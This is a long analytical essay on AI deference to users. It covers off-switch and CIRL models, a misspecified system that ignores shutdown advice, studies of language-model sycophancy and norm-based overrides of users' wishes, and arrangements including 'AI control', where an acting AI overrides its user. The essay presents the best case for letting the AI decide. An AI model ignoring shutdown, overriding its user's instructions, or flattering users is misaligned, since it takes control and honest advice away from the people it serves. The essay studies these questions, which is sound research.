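A robot that does not ask should act if the expected value of u, written E[u], is positive, and otherwise switch itself off. It therefore gets max(E[u], 0). A rational human allows the action only when u is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(u, 0)]. The gain from deferring is

E[max(u, 0)] − max(E[u], 0).

An AI's expected gain from letting a rational human block its actions can never be negative, because such a human blocks only harmful ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this matches the standard theorem in decision theory that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Here the information is the human's choice.

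Suppose u is 1 with probability 0.8 and −2 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Waiting for a rational human is worth 0.8, a gain of 0.4. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.8(1 − e) − 0.4e = 0.8 − 1.2e.

This equals 0.4 when e is one third, so deference stops paying once the human errs more than a third of the time.

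The likelihood-ratio rule gives the same limit. A human who errs a third of the time is twice as likely to object to a harmful action as to a good one, so an objection has a likelihood ratio of 2. The odds of harm start at 1 to 4, so the required ratio would be 4 if the harm and benefit were equal. But the harm is twice as large as the benefit, which halves the required ratio to 2.

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) restates the game using the probability that the human prefers the action and the probability that the human chooses rationally. If harm and benefit are equally large and an irrational human always picks the wrong option, the robot should defer only when the second probability is higher than the first, which means the human must be right more often than the robot on this kind of decision.

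People may err less when more is at stake, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−u/k)), where a larger k means more mistakes. When k is 1, this human allows the good action in the example 73% of the time and the harmful one 12% of the time, and waiting is worth 0.54. When k is 2, the human allows them 62% and 27% of the time, and waiting is worth 0.39, slightly less than acting at once.

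They argue that a machine should not defer to everyone, and give the example of a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the child can't judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. They also warn designers against making a machine more uncertain than the evidence justifies. Such a machine would defer more readily but be less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

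Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow the human's error rate to differ between good and harmful actions. They show that the robot's best move depends on five numbers: the chance that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it is not, and how often the human decides correctly in each case. With the payoffs above, a human who stops every harmful action is worth asking only if they block fewer than half of the good ones, while a human who never blocks a good action is worth asking even if they stop only a few harmful ones. It can therefore be right to defer to a user who rarely objects to good actions, even if they miss many of the AI's mistakes.

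### Learning from a person's orders

An AI that works with someone for months can learn from many of their choices. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses past orders to estimate what the person wants and acts on that estimate. In the paper's model, each action has features, such as cost and speed, and the person gives each feature a weight. The robot can see the features but has to infer the weights. The person usually orders the action with the highest weighted total but sometimes makes a mistake.

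Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that makes the best use of past orders does at least as well for the person, on average, as an obedient one. It does better unless the person never errs. Dawes's equations outperformed the judges they copied for much the same reason. The robot estimates the person's usual weights from many orders, so one careless order hardly changes the estimate. As the robot learns, it disobeys more often, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person. People who make more mistakes have more to gain in the end, but the robot takes longer to learn their weights.

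This argument holds only if the robot's model includes everything the person cares about. Milli and colleagues simulated robots whose models had missing features or irrelevant extra ones. Robots with extra features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, but still did better than a robot that always followed orders. Robots with missing features obeyed too little and could do worse than one that always followed orders.

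Suppose an AI helps someone choose a flat using a model that includes rent and commuting time but not the distance to the person's father. The person asks for a flat near him that costs £100 a month more than a similar one across town. The model contains no reason to pay more, so the AI treats the request as a mistake and books the cheaper flat. If being near him is worth £300 a month to this person, the AI's choice leaves them £200 a month worse off. More requests like this won't correct the error if the AI can't represent what they have in common.

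The damage can be much larger when the stakes are higher. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites a 2020 result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that, under certain assumptions, maximising a goal that omits some relevant features can turn out arbitrarily badly by the standard of the true goal. In a game from *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), a programming error gives a system the wrong model of what the human values in 5% of cases. In those cases it ignores advice to shut down, causing a loss of 50, or 2.5 on average across all cases. The system can never gain more than 2, so its expected value is negative whatever the human does.

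Milli and colleagues propose detecting missing features with a trial period in which the robot obeys every order. For each order, the robot also estimates weights from that order alone and checks whether they would lead it to choose the action it was ordered to take. If its model is adequate, they nearly always will. If they often don't, the model has probably left something out, and the robot should keep obeying. In the simulations, a trial of ten orders made robots with missing features do better and did no lasting harm to the others.

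Suppose someone is choosing between three flats. One is cheap and close to work, another is expensive and far away, and the third is exactly halfway between them in both rent and commuting time. If they prefer the middle flat to both of the others, they can't be going by a weighted sum of rent and commuting time, because any weights that make it better than one of the other flats make the remaining flat better still. Their choice suggests that something else matters to them, such as their father living next door to the middle flat.

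However, the test can miss an omission. If the father lives near the expensive, distant flat, the AI can explain the choice by concluding that the person likes high rents and long journeys. The test is also badly suited to broken-leg cases. If the father falls ill after the tenth order, the model may already have passed the test easily, and the first sign of trouble will be an order that seems out of character, which is the kind a learning robot is most likely to overrule. An AI adviser should therefore treat a surprising request from someone it knows well as a possible sign that its model is incomplete, and ask about it.

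### When each side has private information

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), the human and the AI each have information the other lacks. In the paper's main example, someone wants to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs.

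| The person's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks before running the code, the person can't learn from the request whether the code is legacy or modern. The person then does best to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code has an average payoff of −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it has an average payoff of +2. The overall average is 1. They do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person's answers stay the same, but the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So an AI may have reason to act without permission even when the human is perfectly rational and they both want the same thing.

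Garber and colleagues prove that one side can safely make every decision if it knows everything relevant that the other side knows. When neither side does, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. In one example with three operating system versions, a person who knows only whether the version begins with 1 or 2 does best if the AI always asks. If the person knows the exact version, the AI should ask about only one type of code, because the person can then infer the type from the request.

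Better communication removes the problem in the first example. If the AI could tell the person which type of code it had, the person would run legacy code on version 1.0 and modern code on version 2.0, for an average of 2. If the person told the AI the version, the AI could do equally well by deciding alone. In general, whenever one side can communicate everything it has observed, the other side can make the decision. This is not guaranteed when communication is limited, and in some games allowing the AI one more possible message makes it defer less.

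An adviser and a user can exchange many messages. With the job offer, the AI could explain that its advice rests on salary and career prospects, and the user would see that the father's illness is missing. The user could also mention the illness and let the AI revise its estimate. Either would be better than the user simply accepting or rejecting a bare recommendation. But neither the AI nor the user can communicate everything, and the user may not realise that the illness is relevant until the AI describes what its advice depends on.

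### What the AI would have to know about the person

These models assume that the human and the machine want the same outcome and that asking has no drawbacks. They also leave out any value people place on deciding for themselves, which is a separate reason for deference. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* shows how much the results depend on such assumptions. The off-switch game is based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a general framework in which a machine learns what a human wants by interacting with them. If asking has a drawback, the best robot will sometimes act without asking. Most people, for example, would not want a household robot to ask permission before picking up each mug.

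The number of rounds matters too. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds, and the human responds to the robot's first proposal by telling it to switch off. The robot learns that this proposal was bad, but with 99 rounds left it may do better to stay on and propose something else. Giving the human a third reply, "wait", solves this particular problem, because the human can then reject a proposal without ending the game.

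The AI most needs to know how often the user is wrong. With the payoffs of 1 and −2, suppose a user is wrong 10% of the time but the AI assumes 40%. It acts without asking and gets 0.4 on average, when deferring would have got 0.68. If the user is wrong half the time and the AI assumes 20%, it defers and gets 0.2, when acting without asking would have got 0.4. A language model that gives way to every firm objection behaves as if users are almost never wrong, whatever their real error rate.

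A reader of *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* commented that human mistakes are mostly harmless in these models if the machine knows exactly how the human errs. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot needs less knowledge than this if it chooses the weights that make the past orders most probable, because it will then act the same way whether it assumes many mistakes or few. But this holds only if the mistakes are random in the way their model assumes, with the person always more likely to choose the better of two options. Someone who overestimates rents in every unfamiliar city makes the same mistake each time, so more orders will not average it out.

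An AI cannot learn a person's error rate from behaviour alone, because it must already know what the person wants before it can count their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that any behaviour is compatible with any preferences, given a suitable account of how the person turns preferences into actions. Yet models in which an AI learns about people by watching them usually treat behaviour as the ultimate source of information about preferences, a premise that *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) states explicitly.

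Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that everything a person does is exactly what they want at that moment, or exactly the opposite. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* has a similar ambiguity, because reversing every estimated value and every expert's trust score fits the data equally well. Some assumption about how people err has to come from outside the data. People routinely make such assumptions about one another and often agree, so the problem is less hopeless in practice than the theorem might suggest.

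*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about choices between options, which may reflect how closely people paid attention and what they choose by default. Suppose 70% of people in the user's position choose to stay, which is 0.85 in log-odds, the scale such models use. This could reflect a real preference of 0.85 for staying, or equally a preference of 1 for moving, outweighed by a pull of 1.85 towards leaving things as they are. More choices of the same kind would fit both explanations.

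A longer personal history may not help either. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two possible worlds in which a person leaves the same records but prefers different actions. A method that uses only those records must choose each action with the same probability in both worlds. The probabilities of the two actions cannot add up to more than 1, so the method is wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds. Personal preferences can still be learned, but the AI needs information that differs between the two worlds, which the answer to a well-chosen question may provide.

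Asking for reasons also makes the AI less dependent on the user's error rate. If the user says that their father is ill, the AI can draw on common knowledge of how illness affects a family, much as Meehl relied on common knowledge about broken legs. If the reason is rent, the AI can look up the figure. But if the user says that old friends matter more than the salary, the AI has nothing to look up and has to assume that people usually know what they care about. That is reasonable, though no record of the user's past choices could prove it.

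## What language models do when a user disagrees

When the user with the job offer says, "I'd still rather stay", the AI should become less sure of its advice. If the user then repeats this more forcefully, the AI's confidence should hardly change, because people tend to repeat what they want whether or not it is good for them. If the user mentions that their father is ill, the AI should probably reverse its advice. If the user says only that things at home are complicated, the AI should ask for more detail, because it can't tell whether a decisive fact explains the wish to stay.

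A firm model and an agreeable one both lack this skill, but either can score well on a test with only one kind of objection. For example, if every objection is false, a model that never changes its answer gets the top score.

*Room to Reconsider* (2026) gives a formula for when willingness to reconsider pays off. Let a be the share of questions a model gets right at first, k the share of those right answers it gives up when someone pushes back, and c the share of its wrong answers that it corrects. Accuracy then changes by

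(1 − a)c − ak,

so pushback helps only if a is below c/(c + k).

Suppose a model corrects half of its wrong answers and gives up a tenth of its right ones when a user disagrees. Its break-even point is 83%, so pushback raises its accuracy if it starts below that and lowers it if it starts above. If it starts with 80 right answers out of 100, it corrects ten and loses eight. If it starts with 90, it corrects five and loses nine. In the tests, the small model Qwen3-4B started at 85.9% accuracy, below its break-even point of 93.2%, and gained from pushback. OLMo-2 7B started at 76.6%, just above its break-even point of 74.2%, and lost an estimated 1.2 points, though the margin of error includes a small gain.

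The formula assumes that users challenge right and wrong answers equally often. Real users probably object more often when the model is wrong, so an objection is weak evidence of an error. Researchers remove that evidence when they script the objections, so a model that concedes a little in their tests may be responding in a way that works reasonably well with real users.

### Objections that add no facts

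In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) tested how 14 models respond to scripted objections. The models answered 210 questions on subjects such as health, law and history, split equally among requests for facts, explanations and advice. The researchers then challenged each answer with lines such as "That's baseless" or "You're not qualified to advise on this", in mild, medium and strong versions. The models kept their original claim in 65% of the 32,340 replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with another in 1.5%.

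About 96% of the models' first answers to factual questions were right, so dropping one was nearly always a mistake. The share of replies that dropped a claim of any kind ranged from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for DeepSeek 7B.

The tone of a reply was a poor guide to whether the model had changed its claim. Models expressed some agreement or sympathy with the user in 85% of replies and apologised in 33%, but 59% of the replies with an apology left the claim unchanged. Models apologised in 42% of replies to stronger objections and 23% of replies to mild ones. A user who reads "You're right, I'm sorry" may therefore believe that the model has changed its advice when it is about to repeat it.

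Models referred the user to someone else in 28% of replies to advice questions, compared with 6% for factual questions. Among the advice replies, the rate was 57% for health and 49% for law. Sending someone to a lawyer may be sensible, but it doesn't reveal why the person disagrees. The study's coding scheme had no category for replies that ask the user for a reason, so the study can't show how often models did this.

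Models change their answers more often when a user names an alternative answer than when the user only expresses doubt. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), the question "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers, while a firm false claim changed 15–34%. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) removed the user and inserted the repeated statement "The answer is X", with no source. When X was wrong, models abandoned 66.5% of their right answers, compared with 10.3% when the researchers only repeated the question. When X was right, models corrected 63.1% of their wrong answers. The statement had about as much influence when it was false as when it was true, so a changed answer was almost no evidence that the new answer was better.

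Tests with a single objection can miss changes that appear only after several turns. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, by applying the same pressure for ten turns after the model had made a correct clinical decision. The first change typically came between the fourth and sixth turns. Disagreement alone changed the most decisions, 22.7%, but the model usually returned to its original answer after about one turn. Naming a specific wrong answer changed fewer decisions, but the changes lasted longer, and final accuracy fell to 84.1%.

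### Tone and stated reliability

*Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (An, Song and colleagues, 2026) varied the style of the pressure and kept the question the same. The researchers used about 30,000 multiple-choice questions and six models, and told each model either to put accuracy first or to make the user feel satisfied and agreed with. The user's message could include none, some or all of four styles: giving orders, belittling the model, making future approval depend on the answer, and demanding that the model accept the user's version of reality. This gave 2 × 2⁴ = 32 versions of each question. To measure yielding, the researchers had the user suggest a wrong answer.

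The instruction to please the user lowered accuracy in all six models, but the effects of the user's style varied by model. When the user gave orders, GPT-5 and three open Qwen3 models were more likely to accept the wrong answer, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max were less likely to. The demand to accept the user's reality had the most consistent effect, and in GPT-5 it multiplied the odds of yielding by about 100. But that demand told the model to answer as if the user were correct, so some of the apparent yielding may have been instruction-following.

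*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) later tested eight newer models and found that style mattered much less. Simulated users pushed an answer for three turns, either by simply repeating it or by also using one of 12 additions, such as an appeal to authority or an expression of despair. Models adopted the user's answer in 15.0% of conversations with plain repetition, and slightly less often when users added fallacies or emotional appeals. None of the additions told the model to disregard the facts, which may explain much of the difference from the earlier study.

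The stated reliability of an objection should matter a great deal, and a Bayesian calculation can show how much. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, which of two latitudes was correct for a city. They then told it another language model's answer and accuracy. The researchers had invented this second model, so they could set both as they liked.

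Suppose Gemma is 80% sure, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. Its confidence should fall to

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%,

and it should keep its answer. When the researchers hid Gemma's first answer from it, disagreement moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as the calculation allows, on average. A fall of that size would leave it at 37% in this example, and it would switch. Agreement moved its confidence by about the right amount.

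With two options, a model should switch to the adviser's answer only if its confidence in its own answer is lower than the adviser's accuracy. The table compares this threshold with the confidence below which Gemma switched more than half the time.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Should switch below | Usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

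Gemma usually deferred to an adviser who was right only half the time on two-option questions, which is no better than guessing, unless its confidence in its own answer was at least 77%.

Gemma made an opposite error when it could see its first answer, as a model can in an ordinary conversation. Seeing that answer raised its confidence by about 21 percentage points, although the answer added no new information. Opposing advice then changed its answer 39% of the time, compared with 85% when the answer was hidden. Because the two errors partly cancelled, Gemma's confidence after opposing advice was only nine points too high on average. A model's confidence can therefore look about right on average even when it is influenced by things that should not affect it.

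### Evidence compared with insistence

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared how four small open models respond to evidence and to insistence. If the model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. If the first answer was wrong, the model received a note with supporting evidence, such as the opening of a Wikipedia article or a worked solution. In another version, the user presented the same note as their own opinion, beginning with "I think".

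| Model | Gave up a right answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer given a note | Corrected a wrong answer given the note as the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The two Llama models gave up right answers in response to an unsupported claim more often than they corrected wrong answers when given notes with evidence. Only Qwen3-8B clearly responded more to evidence than to unsupported claims. The low correction rates partly reflect the questions themselves, because those a model gets wrong at first tend to be harder, and some of the notes may not have settled them. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the notes corrected at most 17% of wrong answers in any model.

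Presenting the note as the user's opinion reduced corrections by 7 to 15 points. That caution may be reasonable for encyclopaedia facts. But an AI gets nearly every fact about a user's life from the user, and a model that discounts users' claims will give those facts too little weight.

Training a model to resist pressure can also make it resist evidence. Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to keep its right answers, and on a fact-checking dataset the share it gave up fell by 33 points. But the share of wrong answers it corrected when given evidence also fell, by about 50 points. Training models on the two goals together, keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones, failed to improve both in seven of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Qwen3-8B already resisted pressure well, and further training to resist it made the model yield more on all four datasets.

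Much stronger models show a similar pattern. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) compared how often a model adopted an answer when the user suggested it and when the same answer came from an expert, a textbook or another source described as reliable. Claude Opus 5 followed the user 21% of the time and the reliable source 27% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 followed the user 78% of the time and the reliable source 98% of the time.

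By the usual measure, Opus 5 is by far the less sycophantic of the two models. But on half of the questions, the model's original answer was wrong and the source gave the right one. If Opus 5 followed the source on only 27% of all questions, it accepted at most 54% of those corrections. Its low sycophancy score therefore reflects a general reluctance to change its answers at least as much as an ability to tell good reasons from bad. Instructions meant to reduce sycophancy had the same side effect, and the models they made least responsive to users also became least responsive to reliable sources.

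Shapira and colleagues argue that models yield to users mainly because they give a bare assertion too much weight as evidence, and only partly, if at all, to gain approval. When the researchers told models that only an independent grader would see the answer, the user's false claim influenced the answer about as much as before. When the user and a reliable source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer chose the source's answer more often than the user's. *BASIL* (2025) also treats a user's belief as evidence. It measures how much more a model's judgment shifts when a prediction comes from the user instead of a third party, and whether the total shift is rational.

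If this account is right, a model has to learn which kinds of statement deserve weight, and telling it to please users less will not be enough. In these experiments, the weight that models gave a statement depended largely on how it was presented. When a user merely reported that a lookup tool had returned an answer, most models moved toward that answer nearly as far as when the tool itself returned it.

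Human ratings, which many developers use in training, only partly explain why language models agree with users too much. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of these ratings. In the collection with the strongest effect, raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user's claim was true. A model could still learn from these ratings to favor agreement in general.

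### Putting norms or opinions in place of the user's wishes

An AI can also fail by overlooking what a particular user wants. In *CIDER*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this using privacy decisions. They showed 169 people situations in which someone shares sensitive information, such as a coach telling a friend about an athlete's medical problem. Each person said whether they would be comfortable with each of nine versions of the message, which ranged from vague and anonymous to detailed and named. They then had twelve language models predict the answers.

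All the situations broke ordinary privacy norms, but people accepted half of the messages, so a model that applied the norms to everyone would often be wrong. GPT-5.4 predicted 61.9% of the answers correctly with no information about the person, and 72.5% after seeing the same person's decisions in six other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 60.6% to 72.0%.

These gains are much larger than those for the digital twins given 500 answers about a person, probably because the past decisions closely resembled the new ones. Context also mattered, since GPT-5.4's accuracy was 65.9% when it saw only the person's yes-or-no answers, without the situations or messages they referred to.

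Guo and colleagues examined 433 predictions in which a model got all nine versions wrong. In 261 of them, the person was comfortable with every version and the model predicted discomfort with every one. The reverse happened in 64. One recurring cause was what they call a *norm-based override*, in which the model identifies a person as relaxed about sharing information but discounts this because of a rule about professional conduct. In the coach's case, GPT-5.4 predicted that the person would object even to the vague and anonymous versions. These are only the worst errors, so they don't show that models are too strict in general.

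Models can also put their own opinion in place of the user's. *Advising or Convincing?* tested six models on 220 contested questions. The researchers first made each model choose a side, then started a new conversation in which the user leaned one way or the other. Two other models scored how strongly each reply backed a side, from −4 to +4, with positive scores for the side the tested model had chosen. If a model scores +3 when the user leans towards its side and −1 when the user leans away from it, the average, +1, measures the influence of the model's own position, and half the difference, 2, measures the influence of the user's.

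When the user asked for the best case for one side, all six models argued for either side at nearly full strength. When the user instead described a situation and mentioned a leaning, the models' own positions affected their replies. If the user leaned against the model's side, 46% of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly, compared with 16% if the user leaned towards it. The models differed most on public policy. GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Ministral 14B mostly followed the user, Grok 4.6 pushed its own view, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B reached no verdict in about 88% of replies.

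An adviser who thinks the user is wrong ought to raise more objections, so the difference between 46% and 16% is not a fault in itself. The more serious finding is that 85% of the critical replies did not mention that the model had its own view. A user who isn't told this may mistake a one-sided argument for a neutral survey. The measure is strict, however. Grok gave a verdict in nearly every reply but hardly ever presented it as its own opinion, so its users could at least see which side it favoured.

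When users had to make the decision themselves, the models followed the user's leaning less, while their own positions had about the same influence either way. They also disclosed a view more often, in 15% of replies instead of 8%. So the user with the job offer might meet more resistance than someone who asked about the same choice in general terms.

### Noticing what the user has not said

An AI has to recognise that its information leaves a matter open before it can ask a useful question. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, people's rankings of various items and asked them questions, some of which the rankings did not settle. The models did much worse on those questions because they usually gave a definite answer anyway.

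A person's ranking of many items doesn't settle whether they would prefer their favourite alone or a bundle of 20 others. All four models almost always picked the option containing the favourite, even against 20 other items, and seldom mentioned that this was an assumption. By the same reasoning, an AI told that a user cares more about old friends than about salary, commuting time or the weather might conclude that friends outweigh all three together, which the user has not said.

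Offering "not enough information" as a possible answer helped, but on some questions it led Claude 4.5 Sonnet to choose that answer even when the rankings were enough to determine the correct one. An AI with a similar bias would ask questions whose answers it could already work out.

Gaps in a user's story are harder to notice than gaps in a ranking, because nothing shows that the user has left out a fact such as a father's illness. *The Severance Problem* (2026) argues that language models lack a list of the kinds of personal facts that might be missing. Once a model has a few details about someone, it may answer as if it had much more information and ask fewer questions. In the paper's tests, giving five models an outline of six kinds of personal context to consider before answering roughly doubled how often they identified relevant missing context. On the open models, it also more than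 halved harmful advice and sycophancy.

This is encouraging, but doubling a low rate can still leave most gaps unnoticed. It is also only indirect evidence that asking the user questions improves advice. The outline had models check for missing information, which could make their advice more cautious even without any questions to the user.

More background can make a model's responses worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages from invented users, many of whom made false or doubtful claims. When a profile of the user came directly before the message, models agreed inappropriately about seven percentage points more often. An earlier conversation with a different invented person also increased inappropriate agreement, while a long impersonal text slightly reduced it.

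These results are compatible with the privacy study because the tasks were different. Guo and colleagues asked models to predict what a person would accept, and the person's past decisions are relevant to that. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether models would correct a person who was wrong, and having a profile of the person seems to make models go along with them instead. The same background information could therefore help an AI see how much a user values old friends but also make it less likely to point out that the user is wrong about the rents.

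### From known answers to choices about one's own life

Most of these tests use questions with a right answer, and the same model can behave very differently when there isn't one. Yang and colleagues compared several kinds of question in one experiment, applying the same pressure for each and switching off the models' extended reasoning. They counted how often a model that had not endorsed the user's answer at first endorsed it by the end.

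| What the user pushed | Conversations in which the model came to endorse it |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer to a well-known fact | 1.3% |
| A wrong answer to an easy puzzle | 6.4% |
| An exact figure for something nobody can know | 8.0% |
| One side of a disputed policy | 13.1% |
| A wrong answer to a hard puzzle | 29.7% |
| A personal choice | 77.0% |

All eight models gave way most often on personal choices. Even a model that almost never gives way on a factual test may therefore give way on most decisions about a user's own life.

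The personal choices had no correct answer, and respecting what someone wants is often the right response, so the 77% figure doesn't show that the models were wrong. But the simulated users gave no reasons, so the models changed their replies without having learned a relevant fact. If a model would have endorsed the opposite choice just as readily, its endorsement gives the user no information about which choice is better. Yang and colleagues pushed only one answer to each question, so their results don't show whether the models would have endorsed the opposite one. *Advising or Convincing?* pushed both ways and found that some models follow the user in either direction, at least on public policy.

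On hard puzzles they could solve, models adopted the user's wrong answer in 3.5% of conversations, compared with 35.5% on those they couldn't solve. Models that yielded were therefore mostly deferring to a confident person on a question they couldn't answer themselves. Yang and colleagues then let two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, reason for as long as they could. The rates at which they adopted the wrong answer on hard puzzles fell from 19.2% and 12.5% to zero.

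An AI often can't settle a question about a user's life, just as it can't solve some puzzles, but extra reasoning will help less with the user's life. A puzzle includes all its clues, whereas the AI can't work out by reasoning that the user's father is ill. Some deference to the user is reasonable in such cases, but asking about their situation is usually better.

How well the factual tests apply depends on why the user disagrees. If the user has the rents wrong, they apply well, because the AI can look up the figure and should hold to it. Current models seem good at this when the fact is easy to check, though a user's profile may make them less likely to do so. If the user has a relevant fact, the experiments with evidence are a better guide. They show that models often fail to distinguish good evidence from bare assertion, and that some discount a fact because it comes from the user. Those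 experiments concern verifiable facts, so they are probably better evidence of a model's general habits than of how it would treat news of an illness.

The factual tests hardly apply if the user disagrees only because they value old friends more than money. The user in those tests is wrong by design, so every concession counts as an error. Developers who train a model to score as high as possible on these tests may teach it to argue with users about their values.

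A test of personal advice could score how the advice changes when the user adds information, so it wouldn't need a right answer. Nobody can say for certain whether a user should leave for a new job, but most people would agree that a parent's serious illness is a reason to stay and that a third repetition of the same wish adds almost nothing. Researchers could give a model the same request several times, adding the illness in one version, a repeated wish in another, and an irrelevant remark of the same length in a third. The remark is a necessary control because in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, extra text alone led models to abandon 19.7% of their right answers. A fourth version could hint at trouble at home without giving details, and the model would pass only if it asked what the trouble was.

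## Who should decide when the AI and the person disagree

An AI can weigh a user's objection perfectly and still disagree. If it only advises, the user can ignore the advice. But an AI that sends email and makes payments for the user has to act on either its own view or the user's. Suppose the user with the job offer tells such an AI to email the employer to decline, but the AI still thinks the user should accept.

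### Four possible arrangements

Under *AI control*, the AI follows its own judgment and accepts the offer for the user. Under *user control*, the AI follows the user's wish and sends the refusal without comment. Under *warn and yield*, the AI must first ask for the user's reasons or explain its objection, and then do what the user wants. Under *limited refusal*, the AI may refuse an instruction only in high-stakes cases defined in advance, such as a payment that looks like fraud.

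| Arrangement | The user's father is ill and the AI does not know | The user has the rents wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI control | The AI accepts a job the user should decline | The user gets the better option |
| User control | The user rightly stays | The user loses a job they would have wanted |
| Warn and yield | The AI asks, learns of the illness and agrees | The AI gives the true rents, and the user probably accepts the job |
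| Limited refusal | The AI declines the job as told | The AI declines the job as told |

Warn and yield does best in the table, but only because the user mentions the illness when asked and changes their mind after seeing the correct figure. In the earlier example of 1,000 users, 800 get the better option under AI control and 700 under user control. If a warning persuades the same share of users whether they are right or wrong, warn and yield falls between the two. If it persuades half of the 240 who are wrong to ask to stay and only a tenth of the 140 who are right, the total is 700 + 120 − 14 = 806. A good warning therefore contains facts that users can compare with their own situation, since these mostly persuade people who are wrong, while pressing harder persuades both groups.

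None of the arrangements helps the other 60 users for whom staying is better. They want to move and the AI agrees, so it doesn't warn them.

Limited refusal makes no difference to the job offer, because hardly anyone would list turning down a job among the things an AI may refuse to do. It would matter if a user told the AI to send their savings to an unfamiliar account. Refusing saves the money if a fraudster has deceived the user, but it could do serious harm if the account belongs to the user's daughter and she needs an urgent operation. Limited refusal works best where good exceptions are very rare and the user can act without the AI. A user whose AI refuses a payment can still go to the bank, unless the AI also controls the account.

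### The case for the better predictor

The best argument for letting the AI decide is the record of officials who could override a rule. An estimated 90% of the bail judges did worse than a simple points system, and federal probation officers' discretionary overrides made predictions less accurate. Most of these officials presumably thought their exceptions were good ones. A user's feeling that their case is special is therefore weak evidence that it is, because people who wrongly override a rule have the same feeling. A warning does not solve the problem, since the user can dismiss it as easily as a judge can dismiss a score. On this argument, letting users decide means accepting many avoidable losses so that a few people with good reasons can override the AI.

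An AI that will yield to the person's decision may also do a poor job of warning them. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tested language models as medical advisers to people who either stayed neutral or preferred an inferior option. By the fifth turn, the models had switched their recommendations in 45.3% of cases when the patient preferred the inferior option, compared with 14.5% when the patient was neutral. With caregivers, the figures were 44.7% and 15.2%.

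A model can respect a patient's choice of a worse treatment without changing its view of which treatment is better. The models that switched gave up the decision, but they also stopped warning that the chosen treatment was worse. They deferred to caregivers about as much as to patients, even though patients have far more right to choose a worse treatment for themselves than caregivers have to choose one for someone else.

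### What changes when people choose for themselves

Officials usually decide about other people from a file and a short meeting, while a user has lived the life being judged and has facts no official could have. Users also have less reason than officials to choose an option just to avoid blame, because they bear the result either way. People may therefore judge exceptions in their own lives better than officials' track record suggests.

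A defender of AI control can answer that users can tell the AI what they know, and that having a personal stake in a decision also causes errors. Someone who dreads moving may believe a rumour about high rents because it gives them a reason to stay. The studies of officials can't show how often this happens, because none of those officials was making a decision about their own life.

The argument for letting the person decide combines two claims that need separate support. The first is that people know best what is good for them, which is probably true of some subjects and false of others. The second is that the choice belongs to them, which could be true even if they usually chose badly. If an AI were right in 99 of every 100 disagreements, the first claim would be false for those disagreements, but the second would be unaffected.

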